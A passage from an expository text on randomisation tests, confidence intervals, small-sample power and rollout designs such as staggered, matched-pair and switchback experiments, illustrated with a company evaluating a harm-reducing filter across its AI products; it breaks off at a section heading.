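The average effect looks larger in the second case, but both p-values are much higher. Under the sharp null, the product that fell by 12 would have fallen by 12 even without the intervention, and a fair lottery had one chance in four of picking it. All 32 assignments that match or beat the real mean difference include that product. Among the draws that include it, the real one isn't unusual, because the other two treated scores are ordinary. The rank sum discards even more of the evidence, because it reflects only that the product came first, which would also have been true with a score of −2.3.

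The better statistic depends on what the company expects. If it expects the filter to help every product moderately, and harm counts sometimes spike for unrelated reasons, ranks are likely to detect the effect more often. If it expects the filter to help one or two products a lot and leave the others unchanged, the mean difference keeps more of the relevant information. *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out that no statistic is best against every possible effect. The company can't avoid the choice by calculating both and reporting the smaller p-value, because that can push the test's size above the nominal level.

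Ding and Keele (2018), in *Rank Tests in Unmatched Clustered Randomized Trials*, simulated data from 30 clusters, such as schools, each treated or untreated as a whole. They ranked all the individual outcomes, averaged the ranks within each cluster and ran a randomisation test on the averages. In one setting with normal errors, this test and a standard regression model for clustered data each detected the effect 98.5% of the time. With errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that it has no mean, the rank test detected the effect 32% of the time and the regression 2%. Some of that difference may come from the regression's assumptions rather than its use of raw outcomes, because the comparison wasn't with a randomisation test on the clusters' average raw outcomes. The results do suggest that using ranks loses little power when extreme values are rare.

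### From a test to an estimate

The company can also estimate how much harm fell by using the same test on other hypotheses. Suppose the filter changes every product's score by the same amount c, so that Yᵢ(1) = Yᵢ(0) + c. This hypothesis is sharp too, because subtracting c from each treated score gives what that product would have scored without the filter. The analyst subtracts c, runs the ordinary test on the adjusted scores, and repeats this for many values of c. The values that the test does not reject at level α form a confidence interval, which contains the true constant effect with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this procedure *inverting* the test.

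The table shows the result for five values of c, using the rank sum and doubling the smaller one-sided p-value.

| Supposed effect c | Treated scores minus c | Rank sum | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.1, −3.0, −1.9 | 7 | 0.018 |
| −1 | −3.1, −2.0, −0.9 | 9 | 0.064 |
| −2.9 | −1.2, −0.1, 1.0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| −6 | 1.9, 3.0, 4.1 | 30 | 0.064 |
| −8 | 3.9, 5.0, 6.1 | 31 | 0.036 |

The data are compatible with a fall of 1 or 6 but not with a fall of 0 or 8. The exact limits come from the 3 × 9 = 27 differences found by subtracting each control score from each treated score. The rank sum of the adjusted scores is 6 plus the number of these differences greater than c. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the rank sum is 8 or less, or 31 or more, so the limits are the third-smallest and third-largest differences, −7.9 and −0.8. The interval's confidence level is 212/220, or 96.4%,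 because no cut-off gives exactly 95%. Inverting the test based on the mean difference in the same way gives a slightly narrower interval, from −6.75 to −0.95.

The matching point estimate is the value of c that brings the rank sum to its average under the null, 19.5. This is called the *Hodges–Lehmann estimate*, after Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who proposed it in 1963. For the rank sum, it is the median of the 27 differences, −2.8. This is closer to zero than the mean difference of −3.3, which is exaggerated by the control that scored 6.0.

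Ding and Keele applied the method to a trial in 127 American schools, where a new evaluation system was meant to give teachers more feedback. Using a test based on average ranks, they estimated that feedback time increased by 100 minutes, with a 95% interval from 90 to 114. Using a test that gave extra weight to large schools, they estimated an increase of 79 minutes, with an interval from 21 to 124. Both tests are exact for the same lottery, so a poor choice of statistic can make the estimate much less precise without making the test invalid.

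All these intervals depend on the assumption that the effect is the same in every deployment. Caughey (2021) notes in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that, without some version of this assumption, the usual methods do not justify exact conclusions about the size of an effect. The assumption is often implausible for a safeguard. For example, a product with one harmful response per 10,000 conversations can't improve by 2.8. Feedback time can't be negative either, so Ding and Keele assumed a constant effect only where it would not take the outcome below zero. In the example with scores of −12.0, −0.3 and 0.2, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is −0.7 and the interval runs from −12.4 to 1.3. An effect of −0.7 describes the filter poorly, because it may have greatly improved one product and done nothing for the other two.

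In response to this criticism, *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* (2017) states that the method works with any hypothesis that specifies the effect on each unit, including unequal effects. For example, a company could test whether the filter cut harm by 4 in its chatbot and by 1 in its coding assistant. But there are endless such combinations, and checking them all is usually impossible unless the outcome takes only a few values.

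### Why the analyst cannot leave assignments out

Some of the 220 assignments mix treated products with controls. An analyst might think it cleaner to leave these out, because the filter may have affected the treated products and made them unsuitable stand-ins for untreated ones. The analyst would then compare the three treated products only with the 84 possible trios of controls, giving 85 trios including the real one.

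This test is invalid. At a nominal 5% level, the rank-sum version would reject a true sharp null in 23 of the 220 possible draws, or 10.5% of the time. Suppose the lottery picks the products ranked 1, 2 and 10, whose rank sum is 13. In the full reference set, 31 assignments have a rank sum of 13 or less, so p = 0.14. This test counts only the treated trio and the 84 trios of controls. Just two trios of controls have a rank sum of 13 or less, those ranked 3, 4, 5 and 3, 4, 6, so p = 3/85, or 0.035. The p-value is too small because the two best products were treated, so no trio of controls can include them. The proof of exactness requires the same reference list for every assignment, but here the list changes with the draw. With one treated deployment the problem disappears, because that deployment and the controls together make up the full reference set.

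Fixing a list of rearrangements in advance isn't enough either. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give an example with four observations, which we can treat as two treated deployments and two controls. The analyst compares the real data with two rearrangements, each of which swaps both treated deployments for both controls. If the treated pair has the more extreme total, the real data are more extreme than both rearrangements and p = 1/3. This happens half the time under the null, so a test with a nominal level of one third rejects a true null half the time. Researchers have made a similar mistake with "balanced" permutations, which keep exactly half of the original treated group treated. Ramdas and colleagues cite work showing that these can make a test reject much too often, particularly at low nominal levels.

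A restricted reference set can still be valid if the analyst chooses it properly. Zhang and Zhao divide all the possible assignments into separate classes and compare the real one only with others in its class. For instance, if the lottery picked two consumer products and one business product, the analyst could compare that draw only with others that have the same split. Each assignment belongs to exactly one class, so all the members of a class are compared with the same list, and the counting proof applies within the class. The analyst can also safely use a set of rearrangements that forms a *group*, which means that performing any two of them in succession gives a rearrangement that is also in the set.

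Ramdas and colleagues also describe a repair for sets that are not groups, which the statisticians Hemerik and Goeman had proposed earlier. The analyst draws one rearrangement from the set at random, applies its reverse to the data, and then applies each rearrangement in the set to the result. This restores validity because the random starting point hides which version of the data in the list was the real one. In their four-observation example, the repaired test gives p = 1/3 only one time in six. Ramdas and colleagues proved that the repair also works when the analyst only samples rearrangements from the set. *Restricted Block Permutation for Two-Sample Testing* (2025) uses this result to justify a test that considers only certain swaps within blocks, which takes much less computing when the full set is enormous. A company with twelve products doesn't need this shortcut because it can use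 all 220 assignments.

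## Checking beforehand whether the test can reject

If a company puts its filter in one of twelve products, a randomisation test can't give a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. The test therefore can't reject at the 5% level, even if the filter eliminates harm in that product. The company can find this out before the rollout, because the limit depends only on how many products there are and how many get the filter.

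### The smallest possible p-value

The best possible result is that the treated deployments take the N1 lowest places without ties, so that only the actual assignment counts towards the p-value. With C(N, N1) equally probable assignments, the smallest one-sided p-value is

1 / C(N, N1).

| Treated | N = 6 | N = 7 | N = 12 | N = 20 | Smallest N for 5% | Smallest N for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
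| 1 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0009 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 7 | 9 |

To be able to reject at the 5% level, the test needs at least 20 deployments in total if one was treated, 7 if two were treated (smallest possible p-value 1/21) and 6 if three were treated (1/20). Restricting the lottery raises the smallest possible p-value. If one product is drawn from each of three groups of four, it is 1/64 (0.016), compared with 1/220 if three are drawn freely from all twelve.

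Alvarez and colleagues ask for at least 20 controls to test a single treated unit at the 5% level, whereas the table implies 19. With 19 controls the smallest possible p-value is exactly 0.05, so the test can reject if the company uses the rule p ≤ 0.05, which keeps the test valid, but not if it requires p < 0.05.

A two-sided test based on the rank sum needs more deployments than a one-sided test, because the highest and lowest possible rank sums are equally far from the average and both count towards the p-value, which doubles its smallest possible value. With one treated deployment the test needs 40 deployments in total, with two it needs 10, and with three it needs 8. A test based on the difference in means can avoid this doubling when the two groups differ in size, because a large enough difference in one direction can exceed every possible difference in the other.

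The smallest possible p-value also depends on which effect the company tests. *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (Austin, Karim and colleagues, 2026) considers eight states, where one adopts a law early and another adopts it late. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to assign the two dates, so the smallest p-value for the average effect in both states is 1/56, or 0.018. A test of the effect in one particular state uses only the 14 assignments in which that state adopts the law, which raises the smallest p-value to 0.071. For an early adopter's effect before the second date, there are only seven assignments, and the smallest p-value is 0.143. A company could similarly have enough deployments to test its filter overall but too few to test it in the homework helper alone.

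### Size with one treated deployment

Having a smallest p-value below 5% doesn't mean that the test's size is close to 5%. With one treated deployment and no ties, the p-value is the rank divided by N, and under the sharp null hypothesis a fair lottery makes every rank equally probable. The test rejects when the rank is at most Nα, and ranks are whole numbers, so its exact size is

⌊Nα⌋ / N,

where ⌊Nα⌋ is Nα rounded down. Lei and Sudijono (2025), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, give this formula for placebo tests, which pretend in turn that each control was the treated unit. At a nominal 5%, the size jumps as deployments are added:

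| N | Ranks that lead to rejection | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | none | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 39 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 40 | 1 or 2 | 5.0% |

Between 20 and 39 deployments, each extra control makes the test more conservative, because the treated deployment still has to rank first, but among more deployments. Treating several deployments doesn't always prevent the test from being conservative. With two treated among twelve, the rank-sum test rejects in two of 66 assignments, so its size is 3.0%. The size was exactly 5% with three treated among twelve only by coincidence.

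When the size is zero, the test can't detect any effect. A different statistic wouldn't help, because Lei and Sudijono prove that no p-value can have power when α is below 1/N if it uses no extra randomness and is valid for every fixed set of outcomes. The same data could have arisen without an effect. Suppose a test rejects because harm fell by 100 in the one treated product among twelve. Harm in that product might have fallen by 100 anyway. If so, a fair lottery would still pick that product with probability 1/12, and the test would reject a true null hypothesis at least 8.3% of the time. A test that keeps its size at or below 5% in every case therefore can't reject here. The result doesn't apply to Lei and Sudijono's own leave-two-out test, which is designed to control only the average false-rejection rate over the data sets that might have arisen.

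Confidence intervals have the same limit. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (Liu and Xu, 2026) inverts a similar test and shows that the interval contains the true effect with probability at least 1 − ⌊Nα⌋/N if the N units are exchangeable. If α is below 1/N, the test can't reject any supposed effect, so the interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. For the treated product that scored −8, with nine controls scoring from −5 to 5, inverting the two-sided test based on the mean difference gives a 90% interval from −14.25 to −1.75. The 95% interval is unbounded in both directions because 0.05 is below 1/10.

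### Ties when harm is rare

Ties can raise the smallest p-value further. Suppose a company puts a filter in one of its 20 products and counts serious incidents in the following month. The treated product has zero incidents, the best possible result, but so do eight of the 19 controls. Nine of the 20 products, including the treated one, did at least as well as the treated product, so p = 9/20, or 0.45. The test's size is zero even with 20 deployments, because no product could have ranked first alone.

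Ties at the lowest score limit how much it helps to treat more products. If nine of the twenty products have no incidents and all three treated products are among them, 84 of the 1,140 possible draws would have picked three incident-free products, so p is 0.074. With four treated products, all among the nine, p would be 126/4,845, or 0.026. Before the rollout, the company can count how many products share the lowest score in an ordinary month. If many do, it needs a longer window or a finer measure, such as the failure rate on a fixed set of prompts. Change scores may also separate products that tie on a simple count, since a fall from twelve incidents to none is larger than a fall from one to none.

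Another solution is to rank tied outcomes by a rule chosen in advance. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (Habiger and Rudra, 2026) illustrates this with five yes-or-no trials that each succeed half the time under the null hypothesis. A test at the 10% level can reject after five successes, which has probability 3.1%. If it also rejected after any four successes, its size would be 18.8%. But there are five ways to get four successes, and an analyst who has ordered them beforehand can reject for the first two, which raises the size to 9.4%. Similarly, a company could rank products without serious incidents by their number of minor ones. The null hypothesis would then have to cover minor incidents too, and a rejection might reflect an effect only on those. If the company has twelve products and treats one, a tie-breaker can't bring the p-value below 1/12, because each assignment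 has that probability.

### Ways to make a coarse test reject

*Randomised p-values* use a second random draw, like Hoeffding's, to make the size exact. The analyst draws U uniformly between 0 and 1 and subtracts U/N from the ordinary p-value. If the treated product ranks first of twelve, the result is (1 − U)/12, which is 0.05 or less with probability 0.6. Under the null hypothesis the product ranks first with probability 1/12, so the size is 0.6/12, or 5%. However, even an enormous effect leads to rejection only 60% of the time. MacKinnon and Webb (2018), in *Wild Bootstrap Randomization Inference for Few Treated Clusters*, also object that two researchers with the same data will get different p-values.

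Lei and Sudijono add that an analyst can try random seeds until one gives a small p-value. With three attempts, the chance of at least one rejection for a first-ranked product rises from 60% to 94%. An outside party could prevent this by drawing U publicly, but whether the company credits its filter would still depend partly on luck. Replacing U with one half gives the *mid-p-value*, which removes the random draw, but the test's actual size can then exceed its nominal size. A product ranked first of twelve gets a mid-p-value of 0.042, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis 8.3% of the time.

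Another practice is to leave the treated deployment out of the count and divide the number of controls that match or beat it by N0, the total number of controls. A treated deployment that ranks first of twelve then has a p-value of 0/11, or zero. Under the null hypothesis it would still rank first one time in twelve, so the test's size is again 8.3%. With 30 deployments, this calculation also rejects at the 5% level when the treated deployment ranks second, which raises the size from 3.3% to 6.7%. MacKinnon and Webb consider a policy in one of Canada's ten provinces. If that province ranks first, the p-value is zero when it is left out of the count and 0.1 when it is included. They conclude that rejecting at the 5% level would never be reasonable.

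A company can instead choose a higher α and announce it before seeing the results. With one treated product among twelve, a nominal level of 10% gives a size of 8.3%, so the company accepts that it will conclude a useless filter worked in one of every twelve such trials, on average. With 39 deployments, raising α only slightly, from 5% to 5.2%, lets the test reject for the second rank as well as the first and doubles its size from 2.6% to 5.1%. The company has to announce α first because choosing 10% after seeing p = 0.083 doesn't limit the false-rejection rate to 10%.

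Small reference sets are common in economics, where researchers often compare one treated place with a weighted average of untreated places, called a synthetic control. In Lei and Sudijono's list of such studies, at least five of the twenty with a single treated unit and one adoption date had fewer than 19 controls. One of these, on the effect of Hurricane Iniki on a Hawaiian county, had only three controls, so its placebo p-value could not be below 0.25.

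*Smoothed p-values* use the distances between scores as well as their order. Let t be the actual mean difference and t₁, …, t_S the differences under the S other assignments. The smoothed two-sided p-value is

p = (1/S) Σⱼ [1 − Φ((|t| − |tⱼ|)/h)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and h sets the amount of smoothing. In effect, the method replaces each tⱼ with a small bell curve and measures how much of the curves lies beyond t. For the treated product that scored −8 against nine controls, the rule MacKinnon and Webb use for 5% tests gives h ≈ 2.1 and p ≈ 0.036, compared with an ordinary p-value of 0.1. If the product had scored −16, the smoothed p-value would be below 0.00001, but the ordinary one would still be 0.1.

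The lottery alone can't justify such small p-values, because it would have picked that product one time in ten whatever its score. They depend on the assumption that all scores come from one smooth distribution, and ten observations are too few to estimate its tails well. In MacKinnon and Webb's simulations with one treated cluster, smoothing worked well with more than about 25 clusters but rejected far too often with very few. With two treated clusters, the version based on t-statistics worked well with nine or more clusters. The example has one treated product out of ten, which is in the range where smoothing is least reliable, so its p-value of 0.036 shouldn't count as a rejection at the 5% level.

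Smoothing can also leave a test conservative. Austin and colleagues used it whenever there were fewer than 99 alternative assignments. In simulations that applied imaginary laws to real earnings data, 40 states took part and one adopted the law at each of two dates. At a nominal 5% level, tests of the effect in a single state rejected between 3.2% and 4.1% of the time.

MacKinnon and Webb propose a different way to enlarge a small reference set. They fit a model with no treatment effect, multiply each cluster's residuals by a random number such as 1 or −1 to create artificial data sets, and add the statistics from those data sets to the reference set. In their simulations with one treated cluster, the false-rejection rate was close to 5% except when there were very few clusters. They give no proof, and the simulated clusters had equal sizes and equally variable errors. For a company whose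 products differ in size and error variability, announcing a higher α is more transparent and needs no further assumptions.

### How power depends on both groups

A test that can reject may still have little power. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review systems on eight pieces of code with planted defects. With so few cases, a two-sided sign test at a nominal 5% level rejects only if all eight favour the same system, so its size is 0.0078. A system that won each case with probability 0.8 would win all eight only 17% of the time.

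For a treated and a control group with equally variable scores, the standard error of the mean difference is

σ√(1/N1 + 1/N0),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single change score. With one treated deployment it can't fall below σ, however many controls there are. With three treated and nine controls it is 0.67σ.

The next table shows the power of the one-sided rank-sum test at a nominal 5% level, calculated for normally distributed scores. If σ is 8 percentage points, an effect of 2σ is a fall of 16 points.

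| Treated | Controls | Effect of 1σ | Effect of 2σ | Effect of 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 23% | 56% | 85% |
| 1 | 38 | 15% | 45% | 78% |
| 1 | unlimited | 26% | 64% | 91% |
| 2 | 5 | 25% | 61% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 26% | 62% | 89% |

Three treated deployments and three controls give almost as much power as one treated deployment with unlimited controls. With one treated deployment, going from 19 controls to 38 reduces power because the test's size falls from 5% to 2.6%. A 39th control restores the size to 5% and raises the power for a 2σ effect to 60%. If the company with twelve products treats only one of them, its test cannot reject at the 5% level. If it treats three, a test based on a known σ would detect a 2σ effect 91% of the time, and the rank-sum test would detect it somewhat less often.

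Real scores may not be normal, so the company should also calculate power from its own records. It can take change scores from a period when no product received the mitigation, add an assumed effect to each possible treated group in turn, and count how often the test rejects. Lei and Sudijono did something similar with cigarette sales. They left out California, which had raised its cigarette tax, and repeatedly drew 30 of the other 38 states. In each draw, they picked one state at random and lowered its sales by up to about three standard deviations. At a nominal level of 2%, the exact placebo test never rejected, because the smallest p-value it can give with 30 states is 1/30, which is more than 0.02.

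With one treated product among twenty, this calculation can be done by hand. The test rejects only if the treated product ranks first, so its score without the filter must be above the lowest score by less than the size of the effect. Suppose the scores without the filter run from −9.5 to 9.5 in steps of 1. A filter that reduces harm by 5 would lead to rejection for five of the twenty possible choices of treated product, and one that reduces it by 10 would do so for ten. Only an effect larger than 19, the gap between the best and worst products, would guarantee rejection. If the lowest score were −30 instead of −9.5, the power against an effect of 10 would fall from 50% to 5%, equal to the test's false-rejection rate.

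## Planning a rollout so that it can be tested

A company often can't change how many deployments it has, but it can decide how to introduce the mitigation. If chance determines which deployments get it, or when, the analyst has a valid reference set. Some ways of arranging this leave people without protection for longer than others.

### Drawing lots for who goes first

The simplest plan is to choose at random which deployments get the mitigation first and to give it to the others when the test ends. The analyst then shuffles the labels "treated" and "control", as in the earlier examples with three products out of twelve. The company has to accept the first draw, because if managers redraw until they like the result, the 220 possible assignments are no longer equally probable.

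If a company can install a filter in only three of its twelve products this month, nine have to wait anyway, and a lottery doesn't make the average wait longer. But a lottery may leave the most dangerous product waiting, so the company can give that product the filter at once, leave it out of the test and draw lots among the rest. Choosing two of the remaining eleven gives 55 possible assignments, so p can still be as low as 0.018. A lottery is hard to defend when the company could install a mitigation everywhere immediately and already has good evidence that it prevents serious harm.

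### Randomising the order of a staggered rollout

Companies often install a safeguard in one product after another. If they randomise the order, the analyst can test the effect by shuffling that order instead of the treated and untreated labels. With six products treated one per month, there are 6! = 720 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/720, or about 0.0014. Chen (2026), in *Randomization inference on cell effects under absorbing treatment onset*, notes that this design needs at least four units to reject at the 5% level, since three units have only six orders.

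A wave can also contain several products. *Model-assisted inference for dynamic causal effects in staggered rollout cluster randomized experiments* (2025) describes designs in which the experimenters fix the number of units in each wave, choose at random which units go in which wave, and may leave some untreated throughout. There are 90 ways to assign six products to three waves of two.

The test statistic has to depend on the order in which products get the filter. Comparing average harm across all six products before the first wave and after the last gives the same number for every order, so p is always 1. Comparing the three treated products with the three untreated ones after the third wave is better, but the result depends only on which three went first. There are 20 possible sets of three, so p can't fall below 0.05. To use all 720 orders, the analyst can fit a regression to every month's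 data, with a term for whether each product had the filter yet and adjustments for product and month. The statistic is the filter's coefficient, recalculated under each order.

A better statistic also makes the estimate more precise. In the Melbourne hospital trial, adjusting for differences between wards narrowed Zhang and Zhao's 90% confidence interval for the effect on the logarithm of patients' length of stay from (−0.09, 0.72) to (0.06, 0.30).

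The company can draw a separate start date for each product instead of shuffling a fixed set of dates. With K possible dates and N products there are Kᴺ assignments, so one product with 20 possible dates, or two with five each, is enough to make rejection at the 5% level possible. Good power requires far more. In Chen's simulations of an effect of one standard deviation of the period-to-period noise, a rank-sum test detected the effect 80% of the time when one unit had 200 possible dates, or when four units had 20 each. With weekly data and a few extra weeks at either end, the test would take about four years with one product but under seven months with four. A correlation of 0.5 between successive periods roughly tripled the number of dates needed. Recording more periods without widening the range of possible dates didn't raise power.

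The analyst has to use the dates the lottery assigned, even if a product team installs the filter late, because the actual installation dates may depend on how the product was doing.

Every product eventually gets the filter, but the last of six waits five months longer than the first. If early results suggest a large benefit, the company will want to give the filter to the remaining products sooner. It should write a stopping rule into the plan, so that the analyst can apply the same rule under every possible rollout order.

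### Tossing a coin within matched pairs

When deployments differ greatly, the company can pair those with similar audiences, sizes and past harm rates, then toss a coin for each pair to decide which deployment gets the mitigation. The analyst then swaps labels only within pairs. Four pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, so p can't fall below 1/16 (0.063) and the test can't reject at the 5% level. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32 (0.031).

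Suppose there are five pairs, and the treated product's change score minus its partner's is −5, −4, −3, −2 and +1. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the opposite toss would have reversed the sign of a pair's difference. The total is −13, and the only lower total is −15, when all five differences are negative. Two of the 32 possible sets of tosses therefore give a total of −13 or lower, so p = 2/32, or 0.063. The test doesn't reject the null, even though the filter did better in four of the five pairs. With five pairs, it can reject only if all five favour the mitigation. With six, it can still reject if one pair doesn't favour the mitigation, but only if that pair's difference is the smallest or second smallest in size.

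Choosing any five of ten products at random allows 252 assignments, whereas randomising within five pairs allows only 32. Pairing is worth this loss only if harm tends to change similarly in both members of a pair. If their change scores have correlation r, pairing multiplies the standard error of the average difference by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. *Inference in Cluster Randomized Trials with Matched Pairs* (Bai, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) proves that with many pairs, matching on size as well as other features improves precision or leaves it unchanged. It also proves that swapping labels within pairs gives an exact test of the hypothesis that outcomes have the same distribution with and without the treatment. The label-swapping test is only approximately valid for the average effect, and only with many pairs.

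Pairing leaves half the deployments without the mitigation during the test. If the company would refuse to leave one member of a pair unprotected, it shouldn't randomise that pair. It can apply the mitigation to the riskier deployment and leave both out of the test.

### Switching the mitigation on and off

A company with only one deployment can randomise over time. In a *switchback experiment*, it turns the mitigation on in randomly chosen periods and off in the others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing platform that tests a pricing rule on a whole city at once, because drivers under one rule would affect drivers under the other. If a company picks six of twelve weeks at random to turn its filter on, there are C(12, 6) = 924 possible assignments. For the test, the analyst shuffles the labels "on" and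 "off" among the weeks.

The comparison is clearest when effects don't carry over from one week to the next. Carryover is likely with an alert system, because a parent who has received an alert still knows about the problem after the company turns alerts off. A filter that blocks individual answers probably causes less carryover. Bojinov and colleagues propose an exact test of the sharp null hypothesis that no sequence of on and off weeks would have changed any outcome. If that hypothesis is true, there is no effect to carry over, so the test remains valid even if the analyst misjudges how long effects last. But carryover often makes the on and off weeks more alike, which reduces the test's power.

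A weaker hypothesis is that outcomes would be the same with the filter always on as with it always off. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, show that carryover can make the ordinary test reject this hypothesis too often when it is true, because outcomes after a mixture of on and off weeks may still differ. To avoid this, they divide the calendar in advance into sections longer than the carryover, keep only the sections that are entirely on or entirely off, and discard the start of each. If on and off are equally likely, at least five sections must remain for the test to be able to reject at the 5% level.

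Suppose effects last one week and the company tosses a coin every week for twelve weeks. The sections are six fortnights, and a section remains in the test only if both its weeks have the same setting. Each has a one-in-two chance of this, so the probability that at least five remain is 7/64, or about 11%. If the company tosses one coin per fortnight instead, all six remain and there are 64 possible assignments. The company therefore needs a reasonable idea of how long effects last before it makes the schedule.

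Switching off a mitigation that is already in place is harder to justify than delaying a new one. It may be acceptable when nobody knows whether the mitigation helps, or when the company is switching between two versions that both meet its minimum standard, such as an old filter and a new one. Otherwise, the company can switch the mitigation on and off in a copy of the product that only testers use, although this can't measure harm to real users.

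### Choosing deployments deliberately

With few deployments, a fair lottery can easily produce groups that differ a lot. Abadie and Zhao (2021), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, argue that experimenters who can treat only a few large units should choose them deliberately. An estimate from a lottery is right on average over all possible draws, but the company makes only one, which may pick an unusual product. Their method selects units to treat whose weighted average resembles the whole population in past outcomes and other features, and weights the untreated units to match.

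Abadie and Zhao simulated 15 units, with average true effects between about −2 and −13, depending on the period. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates.

| Treated units | Lottery, simple averages | Deliberate choice, weighted averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 2.93 |
| Up to 7 | 2.87 | 0.94 |

Some of this improvement probably comes from weighting the controls rather than from the choice of units, and a company that chooses units by lot can still weight its controls. The outcomes in this simulation also depended linearly on the units' features, which suits the method. In a nonlinear version with one deliberately chosen unit, the estimates exaggerated the effect by more than 2 on average.

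Choosing the treated deployments by a fixed rule also removes the usual reference set, because only one assignment was possible. Abadie and Zhao say that reassigning treatment across units is "not appropriate" for their designs, so they shuffle time periods instead. They leave some pre-rollout periods out of the weight calculation, then test whether the gaps between the treated and control averages are larger after the rollout than in those periods. With five held-out periods and five post-rollout periods, there are 252 ways to choose which five count as post-rollout.

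This test is exact if unmeasured influences on harm are exchangeable over time, and approximately valid under weaker conditions. If some products got a new base model just after the rollout, the test could reject even though the filter did nothing. If a fair lottery chose which products received the filter, such an update wouldn't raise the false-rejection rate, as long as the company would have made the same update regardless of the lottery's result.

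The company can combine deliberate choice with a lottery by shortlisting the trios, out of the 220 possible ones, that it considers representative and safe, then picking one at random. The shortlist becomes the reference set, so with 44 trios the p-value could be as low as 0.023. This usually makes sense with three treated products, because it excludes the most lopsided draws and keeps the test exact. With one treated product among twelve, a lottery can't give a p-value below 0.083, so the company gives up less by choosing deliberately.

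### What to fix in advance

Even after a fair lottery, an analyst who can choose among several tests has a higher chance of a false positive. The company should therefore record its decisions before the draw. For twelve products, the plan might look like this:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Change in harmful responses per 1,000 runs of a fixed set of prompts |
| Statistic | Rank sum, one-sided, with low values as evidence that the filter works |
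| Lottery | Three products from twelve, with all 220 trios equally probable |
| Control pool | All nine untreated products |
| Dates | The four weeks before the draw, and four weeks starting on a fixed date after installation |
| α | 5% |

Suppose the company instead measures three outcomes and reports whichever gives the smallest p-value. With three treated products among twelve, a rank-sum test at the 5% level rejects in 11 of the 220 possible draws. If a different 11 draws lead to rejection for each outcome, the company will conclude that a useless filter worked in 33 draws, or 15% of the time. If the tests are independent, the false positive rate is 14% with three outcomes, 23% with five and 40% with ten.

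Choosing the control pool afterwards has a similar effect. Suppose the nine controls are three consumer, three business and three developer products, and that all twelve products are exchangeable. A test against one pool rejects if the treated products have the three lowest scores of the six, which has probability 1/20. The probability that this happens with at least one of the three pools is

3/20 − 3/84 + 1/220 = 0.119.

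The last two terms correct for draws in which the treated products beat more than one pool. The false-positive rate is therefore 11.9%, more than twice the nominal level, even though every comparison uses the same treated scores.

Analysts can also go wrong by choosing which deployment to report after seeing the data. Chen reanalysed a study of a language intervention for eight children with autism, treating the start dates as random. Chen warns that one child's result is valid as a bound for the whole group only if the analyst chose that child before collecting the data. Given the numbers of possible start dates, testing each child separately at the 10% level would produce at least one false rejection up to 37% of the time. Alvarez and colleagues note that when a test groups each treated unit with some of the controls, the p-value depends on the grouping, and they propose combining the results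 from many groupings.

Some choices based on the data do no measurable damage. When Liu and Zhong used the same data to choose the length of carryover and to test the effect, the false-rejection rate in one set of simulations stayed between 4% and 6%. They have not proved that this holds generally, and they recommend fixing the length beforehand.

If the company needs all three outcomes, it can make the choice among them part of the test. For each of the 220 possible assignments, the analyst calculates all three p-values and keeps the smallest. The final p-value is the share of assignments whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the actual assignment's. Suppose the actual assignment's smallest p-value is 2/220, and each outcome has a different two assignments with p-values that low. Six assignments then qualify, so the final p-value is 6/220, or 0.027.

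## Reading a rejection and a failure to reject

Suppose the lottery is fair and the company carries out its plan. The treated products score −4.1, −3.0 and −1.9, as in the earlier example, so their rank sum is 7 and the one-sided p-value is 2/220, or about 0.009. The company rejects the sharp null hypothesis and concludes that the filter changed the outcome of at least one product. The p-value isn't the probability that the filter is useless, and a small p-value doesn't by itself show that harm fell on average.

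Critics have long thought that rejecting the sharp null establishes too little to make it worth testing. The statistician Jerzy Neyman called this null "uninteresting and academic" in 1935, since hardly anyone believes that a treatment has exactly no effect on anyone. Caughey accepts much of this criticism but shows that the same calculation often supports stronger conclusions.

### Rejecting when the average effect is zero

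Suppose that without the filter all twelve products would score between −1 and 1. The filter lowers the score of six products by 5 and raises the score of the other six by 5, so its average effect is zero. In 20 of the 220 possible draws, the lottery picks three products that the filter helps. The treated products then rank 1, 2 and 3, and the one-sided rank-sum test rejects. If the lottery picks two helped products and one harmed one, they rank 1, 2 and 12, and the test doesn't reject.

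The test therefore rejects in 20 of 220 draws, or 9.1%, at a nominal level of 5%. A two-sided test also rejects when all three treated products are harmed, so it rejects in 40 draws, or 18%, compared with 3.6% under the sharp null. More generally, Alvarez and colleagues note that a permutation test may reject more often than α when a treatment leaves the average outcome unchanged but widens the spread. Here, most of the scores in the reference set come from controls, which lie close together, so three treated scores far below them look very unusual. But the filter moves every product a long way, and the lottery will quite often pick three that move in the same direction.

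These rejections are correct, because the sharp null is false in this example. But they don't show that the filter reduces harm on average. After such a draw, the company would see harm fall by 5 in all three treated products and might install the filter in the other nine. Harm would then fall in three of the nine and rise in six, an average increase of 1.7 across them.

We can draw a conclusion about the average effect if we assume that the filter has the same effect on every product. We can also use a studentised test, which divides the mean difference by an estimate of its standard error. This test can be exact for the sharp null and approximately valid for the average effect, but the approximation is reliable only with many treated deployments as well as many controls.

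### Whether the filter helped anyone

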